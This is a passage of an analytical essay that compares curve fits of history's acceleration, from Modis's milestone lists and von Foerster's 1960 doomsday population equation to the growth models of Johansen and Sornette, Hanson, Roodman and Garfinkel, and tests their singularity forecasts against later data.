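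No other choice of constants would make an exponential fit the list. The milestone rate rises from one in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, which is 27 doublings. An exponential doubles at regular intervals, so 27 doublings over ten billion years would come about 370 million years apart. But seven of the doublings on the list happened in the 11,000 years since agriculture began, a period over which an exponential that slow is practically flat.

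An exponential can still describe a short stretch of history. Kurzweil (2003), in *Exploring the ‘Singularity’*, expects the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. A rate that doubles every decade from 2000 gives a similar figure, about 15,000 years of progress at the starting rate. An exponential can also cover a longer period if its doubling time drops at a few turning points, as in the economist Robin Hanson's work on world output. But each drop adds a date and a growth rate to fit.

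### Modis's complexity curve

Modis starts from his assumption that all milestones are equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔT is the gap after a milestone, then the complexity it adds is

ΔC = I/ΔT

The units are arbitrary, but I is about 1 in the forecasts in Modis's 2002 article. The 1950 milestone, with a gap of 45 years, adds 1/45, or about 0.022. Modis and Korotayev therefore use essentially the same numbers.

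Korotayev's horizontal axis is the years left until t*, while Modis's is the milestone number X, from 1 for the Big Bang to 28 for the Internet. Modis uses milestone numbers because recent milestones crowd together so densely that he thinks no exponential or logistic curve in calendar time could describe them. Milestones are therefore evenly spaced on his graph, whether they are 6 billion years or 45 years apart.

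Modis then fits two curves. The exponential is

ΔC = e^(aX + b)

with a = 0.7554, so each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before. For the other curve, he assumes that the total complexity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling M:

total complexity = M/(1 + e^(-α(X - X0)))

Here α sets the steepness and X0 is the midpoint, where the total reaches half its ceiling. The complexity added by each milestone is the slope of that S-curve:

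ΔC = M·α/[(1 + e^(-α(X - X0)))·(1 + e^(α(X - X0)))]

This curve is bell-shaped. Far to the left of X0 it is almost exactly exponential, then it levels off and falls symmetrically. Modis found M = 0.1375, α = 0.7735 and X0 = 27.89, which he converts to about 1990.

To date future milestones, he reads the next value of ΔC off the curve and divides 1 by it, which gives the number of years until the next milestone. The logistic curve gives 0.0265 for the Internet, so the next milestone should come about 38 years later.

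### An exponential that ends in about 2020

Modis's curve is exponential in the milestone number, but as a function of time it blows up. If each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the last, each gap is shorter than the one before by the same factor. His forecast gaps after the Internet begin 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and 0.7 years. Even if the sequence continues forever, the gaps total only 25.3 years, so all remaining milestones come before about 2020 if the count starts in 1995.

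When the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, the milestone rate always follows a hyperbola. Modis's "exponential" is therefore the same type of curve as Korotayev's hyperbola. Modis's singularity date is earlier because he fitted the curve to each milestone's number in the sequence instead of the years left before the singularity.

Modis found the blow-up absurd because it meant that people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed "all the change that can ever take place", and he used this as a common-sense argument for the logistic curve. In his 2012 chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he made the point more mildly, writing that 2025 would have more milestones than the whole twentieth century.

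Modis's logistic curve isn't logistic in time either. After the peak, the gaps between milestones grow from 38 years to 45, 69, 124 and 245, and each gap is eventually 2.17 times as long as the last. In calendar time, the curve looks like a hyperbola with its spike rounded off, followed by its mirror image. In the future half, milestones keep arriving ever more rarely, with no end date. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* treats the first half of a logistic curve as only one of two ways to read Modis's data.

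### Four curves on the same 26 gaps

The table shows four curves fitted to the Modis list, with every gap weighted equally. The last column gives each curve's AIC minus the hyperbola's.

| Curve | Constants | Sum of squared residuals | Typical error in a gap | AIC above the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola in calendar time | 2 | 0.96 | 20% | 0 |
| Exponential in milestone number | 2 | 3.5 | 46% | 34 |
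| Logistic in milestone number | 3 | 3.2 | 45% | 34 |
| Exponential in calendar time | 2 | 615 | factor of 160 | 168 |

The exponential in calendar time clearly fails. The hyperbola's lead over the two curves in milestone number is less impressive than it looks, because the number of years left at the start of a gap includes the gap itself, whereas the milestone number doesn't depend on the gap's length. Suppose the constant is 2, so that a gap should last half the years left when it begins. If 100 years are left when a gap ends, it should have lasted 100 years. If it lasted 200 instead, 300 years were left when it began, and the curve predicts 150. The error is then a factor of 1.33 instead of 2, even though the gap is just as irregular.

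Forecasting avoids most of this problem. Each row of the next table gives forecasts of the next gap from curves fitted to the milestones up to the year shown. The last row includes AI as a 2023 milestone, following Modis's later decision to count it. The final column shows half the previous gap for comparison.

| Last milestone used | Actual next gap | Hyperbola | Exponential in milestone number | Half the previous gap |
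|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1775 | 125 years | 154 | 117 | 157 |
| 1900 | 50 years | 66 | 55 | 63 |
| 1950 | 45 years | 27 | 25 | 25 |
| 1995 | 28 years | 16 | 13 | 23 |

The squared errors, again in logarithms, add up to 0.67 for the hyperbola, 0.96 for the exponential in milestone number and 0.50 for halving the previous gap. Four forecasts are too few to rank the methods with confidence, but the hyperbola fitted the past almost perfectly and still forecast no better than the simple rule of halving the previous gap. All three methods also underestimated the last two gaps.

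### Whether the midpoint has passed

If Modis is right, the milestone rate peaked around 1990 and a singularity is ruled out. His statistical case is that the logistic curve has a chi-square of 20.2 with 24 degrees of freedom, compared with 28.3 with 25 for the exponential. The improvement of 8.1 more than justifies the logistic curve's one extra constant, if his error bars are right.

Almost all of the evidence for a bend comes from one gap. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis says that the two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point, where the exponential is too high. The exponential predicts a gap of about 29 years between 1950 and the next milestone, but the gap in the list is 45 years. The error bar on that point is one of Modis's guesses. With equal weights on all gaps, as in the table of four curves, the logistic curve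 lowers N·ln(S/N) by only 1.9, which is not quite enough to justify its third constant. If the list dated the Internet to 1969, the evidence for a bend would disappear.

Adding AI in 2023 strengthens his case, because it makes two long gaps in a row. The logistic curve then lowers N·ln(S/N) by 5.7. This drop is decent evidence that the gaps have stopped shrinking by a steady factor, but weaker evidence that the rate has peaked, since the 28-year gap is still the shortest on the list.

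It is generally hard to find the midpoint of a logistic curve before it has clearly passed. LessWrong's *technological forecasting* notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks the same as an exponential. The only evidence of the ceiling is the small shortfall of the latest points below the exponential. On Modis's list, this shortfall starts after the fall of Rome, so the estimated height of the ceiling depends on a handful of milestones.

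Modis found some support in the 13 events from Coren's book, which a reviewer had pointed out to him. A logistic fit put their midpoint in about 1860, and he called the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good, though also fortuitous. The 130-year difference is negligible on a scale of billions of years, but it matters for the disputed question of whether change is speeding up or slowing down now. If the milestone rate had peaked in 1860, it would have fallen throughout the twentieth century, when the gaps in Modis's own data became shorter.

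In 2006 Modis also tried another method, based on Kurzweil's description of exponential growth as now reaching its "knee", the point where it starts to look explosive. His article points out that an exponential has no real knee. For world population, US oil production and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), he placed the knee at 3% to 28% of the eventual ceiling, which leaves room for less than a hundredfold increase. For milestones, he calculated that this would put the midpoint at the fourth one after the Internet, in about 2020, when a new milestone would be coming every half-year. He thought this agreed well with his logistic fit, given how crude both methods are, but one has the first new milestone after 13.4 years and the other after 38.

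Behind the curve fitting is a general claim that all natural growth is logistic. In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil agrees that single technologies follow S-curves, but argues that a new one takes over when an old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so the chain as a whole can keep growing exponentially. Modis answers that such chains sit inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that there is a limit, but calculates from the physics of computation that a further improvement by a factor of trillions is possible. If so, knowing that growth must end does not help predict when it will.

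A logistic curve also fits too easily to prove much. Modis (2007) suggested to Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of the method, that anything that grows will fit one. Marchetti agreed and added that anything that begins and ends will too. Modis responded that showing a natural law at work takes "a little more than that".

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses entropy, roughly the amount of disorder in a system, to give a physical reason to expect complexity to follow a bell curve. Cream resting on coffee is easy to describe, and so is a thorough mixture. The swirls in between are hard to describe, so complexity is highest about halfway through the mixing, when entropy is rising fastest. Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy increases, so if entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell curve. He concedes that one can't generalise this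 relationship rigorously.

The analogy suggests a possible shape for the curve but no date. A cup of coffee is close to a closed system, whereas human society receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun. Modis applies the symmetry of his curve to the whole universe and concludes that it is roughly halfway through its life and will end in another 15 billion years. But his entropy argument implies that the universe ends after black holes have evaporated, which physicists expect to take enormously longer. The early universe may not belong on the same curve. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic development slowed down for a few billion years after the Big Bang, and that only a separate pattern accelerates.

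### Forecasts of the next five milestones

Modis's forecast dates changed between his 2002 article and his later update, mostly because he changed the year he counted from. In 2002 he added the forecast gaps to the year 2000, although the last milestone was in 1995. In the update he counts from 1995, as his formula requires. The table also shows the hyperbola that ends in 2029, which halves the 34 years left in 1995 at each step. The exponential dates for the 2002 article come from adding up his forecast gaps.

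| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential, 2002 | Exponential, update | Logistic, 2002 | Logistic, update | Hyperbola, t* = 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2013 | 2009 | 2038 | 2033 | 2012 |
| Second | 2020 | 2015 | 2083 | 2078 | 2020 |
| Third | 2023 | 2018 | 2152 | 2146 | 2025 |
| Fourth | 2024 | 2020 | 2276 | 2270 | 2027 |
| Fifth | 2025 | 2021 | 2521 | 2515 | 2028 |

As of October 2026, the exponential has failed. It predicted infinitely many milestones, not just five, before about 2025 in the 2002 version and about 2021 in the update, and even generous criteria could not produce a list that long.

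The hyperbola predicted three milestones by now, with a fourth due around the end of 2026, but Modis has added only one. The hyperbola's first forecast gap between milestones was 17 years and the actual gap was 28, a miss of about two and a half times the typical error of the fit. This counts against a singularity in 2029 but does not rule out a hyperbola with a later date.

The logistic curve came closest, predicting a gap of 38 years when the actual gap was 28. Modis says that AI arrived ten years early and that his 2002 conclusion now seems reinforced. But his curve rules out a gap that short, because its highest possible value is M·α/4, or about 0.0266, which puts milestones at least 37.6 years apart. The 28-year gap therefore means that this maximum was too low.

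Modis's new fit, to 14 milestones from the use of fire to AI, has a higher peak, which allows gaps as short as 26 or 27 years. Its midpoint is also later, between the Internet and AI instead of around 1990. On this curve, the next milestone is now due in 2050–2052 and the one after it in 2085–2092. Adding AI moved the peak later, as it also does with the hyperbola's singularity date.

The new list doesn't rule out a blow-up either. Fitting a hyperbola to the 14 dates in Modis's 2026 paper gives a singularity in about 2038, with a typical error of 23% per gap. Modis reports an R² of 0.98 for his logistic curve, but he calculates it from the complexity values instead of their logarithms. The last four of his 13 values are much larger than the others, so they almost entirely determine this R². He describes the method as a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure.

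### Who decides what counts as a milestone

All of these scores depend on counting AI as the only milestone since 1995. A supporter of the hyperbola could propose gene editing with CRISPR in 2012, messenger-RNA vaccines in 2020 and generative AI in 2023. These are very close to the dates on the curve, and it would be hard to prove that any of them matters less than the invention of zero. A sceptic could say that none of them belongs on a list with the origin of life.

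Modis made the forecasts and also judges whether they came true. In his update, he suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. When he later counted AI as a separate milestone, he moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the cluster he expects in about 2050. With clusters this flexible, he will nearly always be able to find an advance near the forecast date to count as the milestone.

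Very different events can also be matched to the forecast dates. In the last two milestones on Boyer's list, both set in the future, humans devastate other species and the environment, and then disappear. Modis matched these to 2033 and 2078, and suggested teleportation or the creation of life as a more optimistic alternative for 2078.

Modis argues that people recognise most great milestones at once, as with the Internet and AI, so a recent one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This is probably true of inventions that millions of people use within a few years, but it is less convincing for discoveries like the structure of DNA, whose practical effects took decades to appear. A proper test would need criteria and judges chosen before the forecast date, and the judges shouldn't know what each curve predicts.

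### Measuring the pace of technology alone

Counting only technology, and leaving out stars, mammals and empires, makes the list of milestones less arbitrary. Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev did this in 2020 for the last 40,000 years. They again fitted a hyperbola to the rate of major changes, but its singularity falls in the early twenty-second century, many decades after 2029. If the acceleration has a fixed end date, a list restricted to technology should give roughly the same one.

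Another approach is to count thousands of innovations instead of a few dozen. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) compared a model of unlimited exponential growth in technology with one in which technology approaches an economic limit. The limited model fitted his data better. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its limit and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He also found that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873.

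Huebner's main data came from a history of science and technology that lists about 7,200 innovations, which he compared with world population. He also used US patents per person, which peaked in 1915. The Kurzweil Library's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) quotes him as saying that we are approaching a "dark ages point", when innovation is as slow as it was in the Dark Ages. The blogger Dienekes (2005) gives 2024 as the date of a return to medieval levels. Huebner thought the main obstacle was economic, since many physically possible things aren't worth their cost, but he didn't rule out that the human mind is near its limits.

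Huebner's decline is in innovations per person, not necessarily in the total number. World population grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005, so innovations per person could have fallen by three quarters while the total per year still rose. Even at a medieval rate per person, today's 8 billion people would produce about 20 times as many innovations a year as the 400 million or so people of the Middle Ages. Singularity forecasts are about the total, so Huebner's result doesn't directly contradict them. It does suggest that each additional person now adds less, which matters if population growth drives the acceleration.

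Critics questioned the data. Reason (2005) calls the list of innovations subjective. Its compilers may also have missed recent innovations whose importance wasn't yet clear, which would create a decline at the end of the series. Milestone lists seem to have the opposite bias, towards recent events.

The patent series doesn't show a steady decline either. According to Reason, patents per head had halved by 1985 but were back at 75% of their 1915 peak in 1999. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that patent laws changed a lot over the period, so patents from 1900 and 1990 don't measure the same thing.

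The Adam Smith Institute also reports evidence in Huebner's favour. In 2012 Woodley compared Huebner's index with other measures of progress and found a correlation of 0.865 with the figures in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, so the list does not reflect only one author's judgment. But historians of science read each other's work, so a high correlation could also come from shared habits in deciding which inventions to record, as with the milestone lists of Modis and Panov.

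Huebner's forecast for 2018 is no easier to score than the milestone forecasts, because nobody can measure how far technology is from an economic limit. The forecast for 2024 can be tested in principle, by extending the list of innovations to the present under the original rules and dividing by population. But whoever did this would first have to decide which innovations of the last twenty years are significant.

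## Fitting population and world output instead of milestones

World population and world output (the value of all goods and services produced in a year) each have one figure per year, so a forecaster who fits a curve to them doesn't have to decide which events are significant or which to merge. New figures arrive every year whether or not they fit the curve, so a wrong curve soon becomes obvious.

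The drawback of fitting population and world output is that nobody measured them for most of history. Historians estimate ancient populations from scattered evidence, such as Roman and Chinese censuses and the number of people that a given type of farming could feed. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) takes error ranges from a database for climate modelling. They are ±1% for 2000, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

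The errors are also correlated, because later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30% because of this borrowing, so their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. Roodman found that one estimate of half a million people in the early Stone Age should have been nearly 10 million by its own assumptions about land and density.

Output is population multiplied by income per person, and early incomes are even less certain than early populations. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 dollars. Between the few later dates with estimates, he assumes that income rose in step with population. The economist Bradford De Long, whose output series goes back a million years, calculated early incomes from population growth rates. In both cases, the early output figures are mostly derived from the population figures, so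 fitting a curve to both series does not provide two independent tests.

### The population equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They started from ordinary exponential growth, dN/dt = a·N, where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. In most species a falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food. The three authors suspected that humans are different, since people communicate and cooperate, and a larger group may cope better with nature. They therefore let a rise with N:

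a = a0·N^(1/β)

The yearly increase is then proportional to N^(1 + 1/β), a power above 1, which gives a blow-up curve:

N = C/(t* - t)^β

They fitted this curve by least squares to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958. The result was

- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- C = 179 billion ± 14 billion
- β = 0.990 ± 0.009

with a typical deviation of about 7%. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, which allowed them to name Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. With a margin of five and a half years, the exact day was a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention for the problem of population growth.

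The exponent is close to 1, as in Korotayev's milestone fits. Steadily shrinking gaps between milestones guarantee an exponent near 1, but population data don't, so this result could have been a real discovery about population. However, later fits to similar data gave quite different exponents.

The paper also extends the curve backwards. The curve gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 that the ecologist Edward Deevey proposed the same year. It also puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

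### How the forecast failed

Many writers use a rounded version of the equation, N = 215,000/(2027 - t) million. It gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, when there were about 3.7 billion. For 2000 it gives 8.0 billion, when there were 6.1 billion, and for 2020 it gives 31 billion, about four times the actual population.

The next table compares both versions with the years in which world population passed each billion, as listed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The 2024 figure is the UN estimate.

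| Year | Actual population, billions | 1960 equation | Rounded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.88 | 2.15 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.79 | 3.21 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.66 | 5.38 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.64 | 7.68 |
| 2024 | 8.2 | 63 | 72 |

For three decades, the actual population was ahead of the original equation's predictions. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and population fell behind it in about 1993. A straight line between the 1987 and 1999 figures in the table gives the same year. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts population still ahead of schedule in 1994, but by then the actual and predicted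 populations were practically equal.

The rounded version of the curve is about 15% higher than the original, so population was never ahead of it after 1927. The date when population departed from the curve therefore depends on which version is used.

Growth slowed well before 1993. From 1960 to 1974 population grew by 2.1% a year, while the original equation required 1.7%. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, while the equation required 2.1%. Growth therefore fell below the required rate in the 1970s, but population stayed above the equation's prediction until the 1990s because it had grown faster than required in the earlier years.

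The main reason is that women had fewer children. Roodman cites UN figures of 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. The 1960 article proposed cutting the birth rate by about half, using a control mechanism it called a "peoplo-stat". The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, though no such mechanism exists. Population keeps growing because people live longer and past growth left many people of childbearing age.

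In November 2025, one year before the date, the equation gave 179 billion people. When the date arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), published that day, quotes the demographer Peter McDonald, who says fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites the UN's current forecast that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. It also quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who thinks von Foerster was right about the past but wrong about the future.

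Changing the date doesn't make the curve fit well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the equation, suggests that a date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. It looks that way by eye, but even with the best constant for the seven dates in the table, that curve is 37% too high for 1804 and 20% too low for 1999, because it cannot reproduce a growth rate that rises for centuries and then falls.

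### Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette repeated the exercise with more series. They used UN population figures from the year 0 to 1998, De Long's estimates of world output for the same period, the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790, the S&P index since 1871, and four regional or world stock indices from the twentieth century. They treated all of human growth somewhat like the financial bubbles Sornette had studied.

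For output and share prices, they fitted the blow-up curve to the logarithm of each series. This implies much faster growth near t* than hyperbolic growth does. With an exponent of 1, output would grow as e^(C/(t* - t)) rather than C/(t* - t).

A plain blow-up curve with an added constant gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P. Johansen and Sornette considered these dates unreliable because the data swing widely around the curve. They then added the log-periodic oscillations of the bubble model, which get faster towards t*. This moved the date for population to 2056 and reduced the typical error from about 110 million people to 30 million. A more elaborate version gave 2053 for the Dow. Their overall result is 2052 ± 10.

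The smaller error is weak evidence for the oscillating curve, because that curve has seven constants instead of four and the population series has at most 19 points. The curve makes only about three and a half oscillations in 2,000 years. Population estimates change slowly, so they stay above or below any smooth curve for centuries at a time. A wave with adjustable length, height and starting point will follow some of these swings, whatever caused them.

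Johansen and Sornette also checked how the date changes when they remove the most recent points:

| Last year of population data | Fitted date | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 63 |

They regard the first row as an exception and the other dates as fairly stable. But over three decades of new data, the estimated date of the singularity moved 28 years later, so it was about as far away at the end as at the beginning.

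The singularity date from the Dow is no more certain. Five fits met the conditions for plausible constants, and they gave dates of 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067. The errors of the fits for 2046 and 2053 differ by less than 0.01%. The best fit predicted that the index would be at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow reached 36,000 in November 2021 and 40,000 in May 2024.

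The agreement between population, output and share prices impressed Johansen and Sornette more than any single fit. But population and output agreed partly because De Long had derived his estimates of early incomes from population growth.

They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date. They compare this to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. On this view, the slowdown could mean humanity has already entered the transition to a new regime. This is sensible physics, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because both faster growth up to the 2040s and slower growth from 1970 would support the theory.

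### Hanson's growth modes

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson offered an alternative that doesn't need a blow-up. He describes world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials, or "growth modes", that correspond to hunting, farming and industry.

A sum of exponentials can accelerate even though each part has a constant doubling time. Suppose an economy doubles every 1,000 years, and a new sector a thousandth of its size doubles every 10 years. After about a century the new sector is as big as the old one, and soon the whole economy grows at nearly the new rate. Total growth has sped up nearly a hundredfold, but output is finite at every date.

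The table gives Hanson's doubling time for each mode. The last column is a rough check based on the population and output figures that Roodman uses.

| Mode | Hanson's doubling time | Average doubling time in Roodman's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 233,000 years (population, 1 million to 300,000 BCE) |
| Farming | 909 years | 1,330 years (output, 10,000 BCE to 1820) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 30 years (output, 1820 to 2019) |

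The first two rows agree reasonably well. The third doesn't, partly because Hanson used De Long's series, which adds an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for new and better goods. His 6.3 years is also the doubling time that the industrial mode would reach without the slower farming mode mixed in. World output has never doubled that fast. Its most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

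In Hanson's fit, farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. If the next mode of growth is faster by a similar factor, its doubling time will be between 9 and 16 days. Hanson forecasts a doubling time measured in days, but he bases this on only two earlier transitions, and his model includes no cause for a third.

Roodman points out that Hanson's growth modes may still lead to a singularity. If each mode is over a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, it is shorter by the same factor. An endless series of modes then fits into a finite time, like milestones with steadily shrinking gaps, so Hanson's model avoids a singularity only if the series ends.

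Hanson also drew his data on a log-log plot with t* at 2050. As Johansen and Sornette report, he got a reasonably straight line with wiggles at the transitions. Hanson considers those wiggles the main events of economic history, while believers in a single curve treat them as noise. The choice affects the forecast. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that if growth comes in modes, we should expect slower growth than on a continuously accelerating curve, until a new and possibly much faster mode begins.

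### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to keep the single curve but add chance to it. His model is roughly

growth rate of output = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and δ is a steady loss (or gain) that doesn't depend on the size of the economy. B measures how strongly growth increases with its size. Without the shocks and δ, the model is the power law with p = 1 + B, so any B above 0 leads to a blow-up.

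He had three reasons for adding randomness. First, shocks have lasting effects. Ordinary curve fitting treats each deviation from the curve as a separate error, but a plague or an early invention changes everything after it. In his model, an economy that falls behind then grows more slowly because it is smaller. Second, his data are unevenly spaced, with 5,000 years between the first two points and nine between the last two. This type of model can predict each point from the previous one over any interval. Third, he hoped that chance would make the blow-up possible but not inevitable.

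Using world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated futures blow up by 2047, and the probability that a blow-up never comes is about 1 in 10^69. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, gives the 95% range for the median date as 2047 ± 16 years.

The timing is much less certain in simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. In a set of twenty, one economy blows up by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't by 5000 CE. The median blow-up date from that starting point is 1527 CE. If the model starts a million years ago, humanity has a 98% chance of never taking off.

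The estimate for 2047 changes with the data as follows:

| Data | B | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred data, early figures reduced by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, early figures multiplied by up to 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
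| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Large errors in the ancient figures move the predicted singularity date by only three or four years, provided they all go in the same direction. Recent data matter much more. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 moved the date from 2031 to 2047, so the predicted singularity got only three years closer in 19 years. The same model applied to population gives a later median date, 2175, because population growth has slowed more than output growth.

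Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and then predicting output in that year. He scored each actual figure by the percentage of simulations that fell below it. If the model were right, the scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Since 1960 the scores have been low, including all four since 1990. The model underestimated the speed of the industrial revolution, then predicted continued acceleration that did not happen. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* also dates the end of the acceleration to around that year.

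On a blow-up curve of this type, the growth rate is 1/(B × years left until the singularity). With B at 0.55 and 28 years left in 2019, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year, but it grew by only 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Matching that rate would require about 49 years left in 2019, which would put the singularity in 2068.

This also explains why the dates keep moving. If growth stays at 3.7%, fitting the same kind of blow-up curve to the latest data always puts the singularity 49 years ahead, so the predicted date moves one year later each year.

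Roodman does not expect infinite output. He suggests that growth may still become much faster, with AI as the most plausible cause, or that the model shows how unstable the human economy is and how easily it could collapse.

### Garfinkel's one-off transition

Even the claim that growth accelerated over thousands of years is disputed. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well.

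Garfinkel's first objection is that most premodern growth figures are extremely unreliable. The economist Michael Kremer, who linked population growth to the production of ideas, used a population series that became standard. According to Garfinkel, its figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to a single source.

Comparing two periods before the industrial revolution shows how much depends on such figures. Any hyperbola that ends near the present requires growth to speed up more than fivefold between the first period and the second.

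| Series | Average doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Average doubling time, year 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola ending in 2027 | 3,900 years | 710 years |
| McEvedy and Jones (4, 170 and 545 million people) | 1,850 years | 950 years |
| Johansen and Sornette's figures (300 and 600 million), starting from the same 4 million | 1,600 years | 1,600 years |

Kremer and Roodman rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population atlas. In its figures, the growth rate doubles, which is a much weaker acceleration than the hyperbola requires. If the population in the year 1 was 300 million instead of 170 million, growth did not accelerate until after 1600. The difference between the two figures is no larger than the ±75% error range for that date.

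Roodman's test with lower and higher ancient figures doesn't answer this objection, because changing all the early values in the same direction mostly leaves open whether growth sped up within the premodern period.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel often tests the wrong claim. Garfinkel mostly defines hyperbolic growth as B = 1, where the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, and any B above 0 leads to a singularity. He is right that evidence against B = 1 doesn't count against a singularity.

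But a B above 0 isn't evidence against a one-off transition either. If growth was slow for millennia, jumped once and then stayed high, large economies would still grow faster than small ones, and a regression would find a positive B. The two views differ in that a single transition implies little acceleration before the jump and none after it. Roodman's scores fit this pattern rather well, with three surprisingly high values during industrialisation and low ones since 1960.

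AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* offers some evidence on the other side. It uses a curve with p between 1.5 and 1.75 to calculate the blow-up date implied by growth in each period. Growth from the year 0 to 500 implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the late twentieth century. These dates are surprisingly close together for forecasts made up to 2,000 years in advance. If growth before industry had been equally slow in all periods, the implied dates should have moved steadily later. However, the calculation uses the same kind of estimates that Garfinkel distrusts.

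In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky considers the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, and says he is far from confident. That seems about right for the period before 1500. Better curve fitting won't settle the question, because the disagreement is about how many people were alive in the year 1 and how fast the population had been growing.

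### Explaining the steady growth since 1880

Whichever account of the distant past is correct, a blow-up theory has to explain why income per person in the richest countries has grown at a nearly constant rate for about 150 years (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). Davidson argues that the fall in birth rates can explain both this steady growth and the earlier acceleration. For most of history, more output meant more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. This feedback loop broke once richer families began to have fewer children.

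*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, points out that in models where new ideas become harder to find, even constant growth needs an exponentially growing population, so it is no surprise that growth has not increased since 1880. The same models produce a singularity if extra output again leads to extra people. Roodman's date of 2047 assumes that this is happening today, so someone can accept that history accelerated and still reject the date.

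In work published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus used recent economic data instead of the long historical series. He asked what the data should look like if computing were about to cause a singularity. Productivity growth should be speeding up, for example, and capital should be earning a rising share of income. Whether computing could cause a singularity depends largely on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, since an input that remains scarce and necessary would hold back the rest of the economy. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity is not near.

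Nordhaus's approach has an advantage over all the fits to population and output because it doesn't need ancient data or assume the shape of the curve. His data predate the AI investment of the mid-2020s, but anyone can repeat the tests with newer figures.

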